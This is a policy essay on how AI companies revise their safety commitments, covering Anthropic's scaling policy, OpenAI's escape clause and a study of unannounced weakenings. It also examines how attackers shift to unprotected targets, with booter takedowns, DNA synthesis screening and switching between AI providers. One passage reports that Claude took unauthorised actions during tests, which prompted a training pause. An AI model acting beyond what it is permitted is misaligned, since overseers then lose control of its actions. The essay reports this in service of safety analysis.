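The best-documented revision in frontier AI is that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stricter ones as models became more capable. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic cannot keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

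Anthropic's promise to pause had an escape clause from the start. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, explain that the clause originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened it, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers believed that the promise was unconditional. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

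Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by an employee. That may be right, but narrowing the standard just before it applied looks much like what a company would do if it could not meet the original one.

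### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It lists both the safeguards that the company plans to maintain regardless of what its rivals do and those it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic's own plans differ little from its recommendations to developers on present dangers, but much more on future ones. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The most demanding threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, for which Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models against thieves backed by the most capable states. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test its safeguards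 more thoroughly.

Anthropic also added two kinds of document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress towards them. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its public models and from some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals already create much of the risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

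In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that same argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither situation covers a careless competitor close behind, which is Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite.

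Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two policies would have similar results if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, but it admits that it often will not. That uncertainty used to favour the stricter safeguards, but now favours going ahead with the weaker ones.

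### Rivals and costly thresholds

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. It argued that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, saying that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in different countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

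In the race modelled by Han and colleagues, a safe developer facing a careless one likewise earns almost nothing. But any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument against stopping, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. The argument also depends on how close the rivals are. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise in anticipation of a conflict.

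Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, added an argument about incentives, which Williams and Freund summarise. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have obliged Anthropic to introduce extremely expensive safeguards or stop, so staff had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure. He argued that a company can be more honest about the danger if a declaration no longer has such consequences.

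Evidence from the German banks supports the first half of this argument, since they understated default risk only where the estimate affected their capital requirement. But their unbiased estimates for other loans did not make them hold enough capital. If crossing a threshold no longer triggers anything, firms may report more candidly while the threshold prevents less harm, unless someone acts on the reports.

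Another way to relieve the pressure is to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's external reviewers do part of this work. They can publish their disagreement with a Risk Report, but the chief executive and another senior employee still decide whether to proceed.

### Can a company bind itself?

Critics of version 3.0 objected that a promise its author can change at will is not a commitment. Thomas Hobbes argued more generally in *Leviathan* (1651) that whoever can bind can also release, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". On this view, the old promise to pause was only a forecast of what Anthropic would do, and the new Roadmap is even weaker. The critics also expect the company to drop its remaining promises once they become inconvenient.

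However, a promise can affect behaviour without being completely binding. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose any change, and the board must approve it. Employees who joined because of a promise may object, and some customers may leave. The *L* in the earlier inequality represents these difficulties and losses. They may be enough to make a firm keep a promise to maintain a filter against misuse, but it would lose far more by going a year without a new model.

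Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk while justifying a release would attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

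However, they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They compare three options for the company. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much its own models added to the risk. Or it could have openly dropped the promise and added other measures, which is the option they prefer. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

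Their preference depends on the prediction that Anthropic would not have kept its old promise. If there was a fair chance that it would have, even for a few months, the promise was worth more than they acknowledge. They suggest promises Anthropic could have made without conditions, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

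### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had an escape clause since April 2025, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

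OpenAI's clause is easier to check than the escape clause Anthropic adopted in 2024, because a release is public, while outsiders can rarely tell whether a rival is about to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment, so it would breach its framework if it used the clause quietly.

The clause still lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent a drop that large, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Anthropic's approach since February has the opposite weakness, in that the company has promised less and so has less need of an escape clause.

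### Counting silent revisions

Anthropic announced the end of its promise to pause and explained the change at length. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how often companies identify the changes they make. Zhu gathered the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks, along with what each company had published about its revisions, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how strong the duty was (for example, changing "must" to "may"), what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

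Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, the change counted as announced. It counted as partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the class it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two rates:

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

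strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with a published account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were only partly announced. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30%, and the strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

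| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 6 | 10 | 11 |
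| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 11 | 4 | 9 |

The "weakened" column includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. That share excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as strengthening, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all changes.

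Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up research as a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the 2020–2024 rate. It later removed the figure and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 did not mention that the company had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide these changes, since the people who write such accounts may be more eager to describe what is new.

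The method has several weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude language models did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who designed the rules and held the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases. Nobody else coded the changes by hand. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, which affects only the strict rate. On that sample the strict rate was 58% by Zhu's coding and 52% and 55% by theirs, so the broad finding does not depend on the coder, though every coder except Zhu was a Claude model.

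The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Each change counts equally, so dropping the promise to pause weighs no more than a small change to a reporting duty. The rates measure how hard revisions are to follow, but are a poor guide to how much safety a company has given up.

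Companies have less need to revise vague commitments. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and co-authors scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or to say what capability would make them pause, so they have no promise about when to pause that they would need to rewrite.

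Revisions also make outsiders' grades out of date. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic a C+ in December 2025, two months before version 3.0 of its framework. Zhu recommends that graders state which version of a framework they read and grade it again after each revision.

### Holding models back without a promise

Companies do sometimes restrain themselves to their own disadvantage. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a few partners that defend against such attacks had access. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was answering a critic, and outsiders can check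 the dates more easily than the size of the sacrifice.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced new safety practices in August after finding that its forthcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic had just said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By the start of September, Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning.

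Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei published an essay announcing several measures. Some news reports described a delay in training and others a pause in releases, but these are separate measures.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Current models remain available, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security. Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces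 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Anthropic's pause covers the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. According to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), the pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harm.

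Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. His essay, as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this an "experiment". He wants legislation to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate, because even if six more generations of models lay between today's Claude and a dangerous one, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

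These measures show that competition does not rule out all restraint. Anthropic argued in June that a lone pause would only change who leads, but a developer several months ahead can wait six weeks without losing its lead. The old promise was different because a pause under it could have lasted for years. Investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, though one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

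They are also decisions the company can reverse, not commitments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes them as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, only Anthropic can tell whether it has met its own condition. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, had made this complaint about the September pauses, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

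In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests. On that record, a rival or a regulator could reasonably expect short delays when Anthropic is ahead, but it would be rash to count on a long delay when a competitor is close behind.

### Making promises harder to rewrite

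The easiest remedy is a redline, a copy of the new text with every change marked. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions, though it did not for version 3.0. Zhu traced the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes. By the strict measure, the accompanying written summaries did not disclose two of them. A redline shows every change, but it gives a new comma the same prominence as a lost commitment. It would also have helped little with version 3.0, because almost every line changes in a complete rewrite.

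For that reason, Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. California's law requires a developer to publish a changed framework with a justification within thirty days, and signatories of the EU's code must explain how and why they changed theirs. A company can satisfy either duty by writing that it made its requirements "less prescriptive", without naming the requirements. In the change log of version 3.0, Anthropic calls the new version "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a summary elsewhere. A full list would have had 86 items by Zhu's count, a few pages at most. A company could still hide an important change among trivial ones or describe a weakening as a clarification, but a reader could check each item against the old and new texts.

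Disclosure alone lets a company weaken its promises immediately, while a notice period would at least make it wait. Anthropic, for example, only has to publish a new version of its safety framework by the day it takes effect. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before new economic policy rules take effect, so that a government could not change them to suit the moment. A safety framework could have a shorter delay that applied only to weaker commitments, since there is no need to delay stronger ones. Companies would then have an incentive to label a change as an improvement even if it strengthened some safeguards and weakened others.

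A notice period can also make breach more attractive. In the earlier example, rewriting the policy cost the developer £40 million and ignoring it cost £90 million. If a new version took effect only after six months, the developer would have to stop training until then, at a cost of £100 million, which would bring the total cost of rewriting to £140 million. The developer would do better to ignore the promise, especially if nobody was likely to find out. Notice periods therefore need to come with a way to detect breaches and make them expensive.

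Requiring an outsider's consent answers Hobbes's objection most directly, because the company can no longer release itself. How well this works depends largely on who the outsider is. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the policy, but it does not need the trust's agreement. Fellow signatories may also want to loosen the commitment, as the members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance did when they voted to relax their own climate requirement. An independent body would have less reason to agree, but it would need enough expertise to recognise when a promise had become harmful or impossible to keep. Williams and Freund report Karnofsky's claim that nobody can yet achieve the highest level of security for model weights. If a company had promised that level, the independent body would have to either enforce a promise the company could not keep or waive it.

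Companies would also promise less if they could not revise their commitments, just as participants in the climate experiment could avoid a penalty by setting easier targets. A company could reduce this problem by requiring outside consent for changes only to commitments it is confident it can keep, such as publishing every test result or obtaining the board's approval before a release. It could leave its more ambitious goals open to revision, as long as it lists every change.

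## When attackers move to an unprotected target

Even if every company that makes a promise keeps it, criminals can go to a company that never made one. This is one form of displacement. A bomb-maker whom one chemical seller turns away might try a seller that asks no questions (another target), buy the chemical in another country (another place), wait until the checks lapse (another time) or steal it (another method). Researchers often also count a switch to a different offence, such as a burglar taking up fraud.

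Protection can also reduce crime against targets it does not cover. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, describe this as the reverse of displacement and give two reasons. Offenders may not know how far the new protection extends, so they avoid unprotected targets too. They may also overestimate the extra effort and decide the crime is no longer worth it. A bomb-maker who hears that chemical sellers now check their buyers might never approach the sellers that do not.

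### The case against partial coverage

Sceptics argue that a safeguard with gaps is worthless because offenders go to firms that have not adopted it. If they are right, screening by nine sellers out of ten would be no better than screening by six, and a voluntary pledge could never work, because some firms will always have reasons not to join.

Attackers will move to an unprotected target if they know who is unprotected, can switch easily, and gain just as much from the new target. All three conditions vary from case to case.

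Offenders often don't know which targets are protected. On the Kirkholt estate in England, extra protection for some houses reduced burglary across the whole estate, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Burglars apparently knew about the new measures but not which houses had them. A pledge with a public list of members loses some of this advantage, because the list helps honest customers find careful sellers but also shows attackers which sellers have not joined.

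Switching takes time and skill, and it brings new risks. According to *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide from the same centre, casual offenders tend to give up when an easy opportunity disappears, while addicts and career criminals tend to look for another. Offenders who do move usually choose places and methods they already know. When Sweden tightened identity checks on people cashing cheques, cheque fraud fell sharply, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had switched to likely alternative crimes.

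An attacker who switches to an unprotected supplier may get a worse deal. A seller who asks no questions may charge more, deliver less or cheat the buyer. If a bomb-maker ends up with half the intended quantity of material, other sellers' screening has done some good even though it didn't prevent the purchase.

### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, for example by improving locks or lighting. Many evaluations looked for several ways crime might have moved, making more than 570 checks in total.

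| What could change | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement was therefore far from inevitable. In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could also compare the crime that moved nearby with the crime the project prevented. Where crime did move, the increase nearby was usually smaller than the reduction, so the projects were still worthwhile on average.

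Displacement and diffusion balance overall only because of the checks on place. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared 28% of the time and diffusion 17%. A change of target is the closest match to a buyer changing suppliers, and displacement appeared in a third of those checks. This is less reassuring than the overall figure, but most of them still showed no sign of displacement.

The percentages are rough because they rest on two reviewers' judgments of whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using them only as a general guide. Evaluators also miss offenders who move to another police district or take up a crime that victims seldom report. Most of the projects dealt with ordinary crimes such as burglary, and the casual offenders who commit them may give up more easily than a terrorist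 would.

### Police action against attacks for hire

Internet crime allows a better test of displacement because researchers can count attacks worldwide. In a DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack, someone floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. A customer who moves from a closed booter to an open one still adds to the worldwide total, so a fall in that total already accounts for displacement.

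In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured attacks using decoy servers, which record attempts to use them in an attack, and the running totals that many booters publish. They adjusted for the rising trend and seasonal changes such as school holidays. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) used similar methods and added data from a security company and data on visits to the websites that police had seized.

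| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The site HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police in several countries seize 49 addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

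The 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters. Some of their customers moved to smaller ones, which stopped working properly under the demand. The largest survivor ended up with about 60% of the market. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) also found only a temporary fall in attack traffic. Booters seem to have changed their methods too. From March, the attack totals they published kept rising while the number of attacks recorded by decoys levelled off. Collier and colleagues think the booters had switched to hijacked computers, whose attacks the decoys cannot detect.

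In December 2022 police closed 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, typically within a day, but the new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. The biggest surviving booters did not gain the lost customers. Most of the recovery came from small new booters, and Vu and colleagues could not tell whether those booters' customers had used the closed ones. The closures may have had a smaller effect than the table suggests, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway. All 11 booters that police closed the following May reappeared, most within two days.

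The longest effect came from closing the section of a discussion site where people advertised and compared booters. This shut down no booters, but it made sellers harder to find. Arrests and leaks in the same period may have contributed. Even a small inconvenience deterred many customers. After PayPal stopped handling payments for one large booter, only 11% of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite.

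Closing one booter may also reduce attacks through others, an effect called diffusion. After Webstresser closed, the two largest booters that published their totals reported fewer attacks, although the police had not acted against them. But attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

Reducing demand avoids displacement, because someone who no longer wants an attack does not look for another seller. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing while the number on American targets kept rising, and growth in Britain resumed within months of the campaign's end. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds. They probably worked because many young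 customers believed booters were legal, whereas someone planning a terrorist attack would know it was illegal.

These studies contradict the claim that partial coverage achieves nothing, but they also show that a market with mostly unskilled customers recovered within weeks. A screening rule may have a longer-lasting effect than a seizure, because the seller continues to apply it, while a closed booter can reopen the next day.

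### When 80% of suppliers screen

A simple model shows how much the effect of screening depends on how hard it is to switch sellers. Suppose that 80% of chemical sellers screen their buyers and refuse every bomb-maker, while the other 20% sell to anyone. A bomb-maker picks a seller at random and, if refused, either gives up or picks again.

If bomb-makers can switch sellers without difficulty, none of them give up. All 100 eventually get the chemical, after five attempts on average, so screening only delays them. If they know which sellers do not screen, it does not delay them at all.

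Now suppose that switching is costly enough for half of the bomb-makers to give up after each refusal. Let *c* be the share of sellers that screen, *s* the chance that a refused bomb-maker tries again, and *P* the chance of eventually succeeding. The first attempt succeeds with probability 1 − *c*. Otherwise the bomb-maker tries again with probability *s* and is back at the start, so

*P* = (1 − *c*) + *csP*, which gives *P* = (1 − *c*) / (1 − *cs*)

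When *c* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.5, *P* is one in three. The screening now stops about 67 out of 100 bomb-makers, compared with none when switching took no effort.

| Chance of trying again | 80% of sellers screen | 90% screen | 95% screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (free switching) | 100 succeed | 100 | 100 |
| 95% | 83 | 69 | 51 |
| 50% | 33 | 18 | 10 |
| 0% | 20 | 10 | 5 |

An average can hide the few people who would do most of the damage. Suppose that 90 of the 100 are casual and try again 30% of the time, while ten are determined and try again 95% of the time. About 32 succeed in total, much as before, but the screening stops roughly three-quarters of the casual group and only one or two of the determined ten. It therefore prevents most of the damage if all 100 would do similar amounts, but little of it if the determined ten would do nearly all.

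### DNA synthesis screening

Companies that make synthetic DNA face this problem. They produce genetic sequences to order, almost always for legitimate research, but a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the industry's precautions to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written software that companies could use voluntarily to check orders. Careful companies also check who the customer is.

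Screening coverage can be measured by share of production capacity or by share of companies. A consortium that leading DNA manufacturers formed in 2009 has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's capacity. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets a goal for 2030 that more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers. If ten large companies made 80% of the DNA and forty small ones made the rest, screening by the ten would cover 80% of capacity but only 20% of companies. The share of companies matters more for displacement because it affects how many alternatives a refused customer has.

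Screening DNA orders costs money and slows them, so a company that skips it can charge less. Some manufacturers have therefore asked for a law that binds their competitors too. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter signed in June by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The manufacturers have a commercial interest in such a law, but it would also remove the competitive disadvantage of screening.

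The United States has so far relied on conditions attached to federal funding. Under the White House's April 2024 framework, researchers with federal life-science grants had to buy synthetic nucleic acids from companies that screened orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement appeared on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the changes. Recipients of federal life-science money must buy from certified suppliers, which have to verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, whereas suppliers previously vouched for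 their own. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in laboratories. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with many federally funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to screen. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to be buying with federal funds, so the policy affects misuse mainly by giving suppliers a reason to screen.

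By the model's standards, DNA screening faces an unfavourable kind of offender. Turning synthetic DNA into a weapon takes skill and patience, so anyone able to do it would probably not give up after one refusal. Partial screening can still delay such a person and create a record for investigators. Sentinel Bio also wants policies and disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which companies might accept an order. This would deliberately create the kind of uncertainty that protected the Kirkholt houses, though nobody has measured whether it works for DNA.

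### Switching between AI providers

People who misuse AI can switch targets more easily. Someone refused by one chatbot can open an account with another company in minutes, and users openly discuss which models refuse least. Some developers also publish a model's weights, which lets anyone run a copy. Developers of these open-weight models cannot see what people ask the copies or ban anyone from using them.

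In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect unprotected alternatives to multiply as training gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and within two years another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As the number of developers grows, some will choose not to use safeguards. The French company Mistral, for example, released some model weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own moderation.

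The main obstacle to displacement is therefore the quality of the substitute. Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed models by some months. A filter achieves little if it blocks help that an unguarded model gives equally well, and more if only the guarded model can give it. Even then, the protection lasts only until an unguarded model catches up. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in September, the filter has delayed attackers by eight months. That delay is useful if defenders prepare during it, as Anthropic's partners could when the company gave them early access to its Mythos-class models in 2026.

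AI companies' reports describe people using several models. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a Russian influence operation had used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. In February 2026, it described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but some weeks later the user asked it to edit a report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

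The second case looks like displacement, but the user also came back to the model that had refused, presumably because it was better or more convenient for the editing, and this let OpenAI learn about the campaign. Neither case shows how common switching is. A company sees only its own service, so when a person disappears from its records, it can't tell whether they moved entirely to an open-weight model or gave up.

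### Closing the gaps

Requiring safeguards of every supplier is the most direct remedy, and the only one in the model that works when nothing hinders attackers from switching suppliers. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend requirements beyond federally funded buyers. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every DNA supplier, reseller and manufacturer of synthesis machines selling to American or foreign customers.

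A national law does not cover a foreign company that sells only abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could still spread, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to follow them. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and the European Commission has included screening in its proposed biotechnology law, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules that bind it. Universal duties are harder to apply to AI because governments cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

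Another approach is to control something that every supplier needs. The police could close so many booters in 2022 because American companies had registered 43 of the 49 web addresses (88%). By the following May, the American share was 69%. That figure covers only 13 addresses, so the drop may be partly chance, but it is consistent with booters moving to companies outside the United States. This kind of control lasts longer when the shared resource is hard to replace. AI developers need advanced chips and large data centres to train the most capable models, but depend on them much less to run a small existing model.

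Reporting flagged orders to the authorities makes it riskier to try again. Under the new American policy, screening systems will report flagged DNA orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. In the model, 83% of the determined bomb-makers succeed when 80% of sellers screen. If each refusal also gave the police a 30% chance of stopping the bomb-maker, the chance of another attempt would fall from 95% to about 67%, and only 43% would succeed. If coverage rose to 95% of sellers instead, 51% would still succeed. The 30% is an assumption, and a real system would flag many innocent customers, whom investigators would have to clear quickly. The gain disappears if bomb-makers know which sellers do not screen, because they would never trigger a warning.

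### Preparing for misuse that gets through

Some misuse will get past any of these controls, so societies also need to limit the damage. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing who has access to it. They divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and plant false documents on its servers so that whatever the criminal steals is less useful (remedy). These measures don't depend on which model wrote the emails, so the criminal can't get around them by changing AI providers.

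*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), which covers biological threats, gives detection, attribution, response and resilience their own chapters alongside prevention. Attribution, or working out who was responsible for an attack, could deter even someone who has found a careless DNA supplier. Early detection of an outbreak would reduce the harm wherever the DNA came from.

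Adaptation can also displace attacks, since a criminal may move from a company that trains its staff well to a competitor that doesn't. Measures that protect everyone, such as monitoring for new diseases or fixing a flaw in widely used software, avoid this problem, but no single company has much reason to pay for them. They also take time to build, so the delay that partial safeguards provide is most valuable when someone uses it to prepare.

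## When attackers learn to defeat a safeguard

An attacker who can't find an unprotected target can study a protected one instead. Attackers have a second-mover advantage because defenders usually have to choose a safeguard first and leave it in place, so attackers can examine it, test it and work out how to defeat it.

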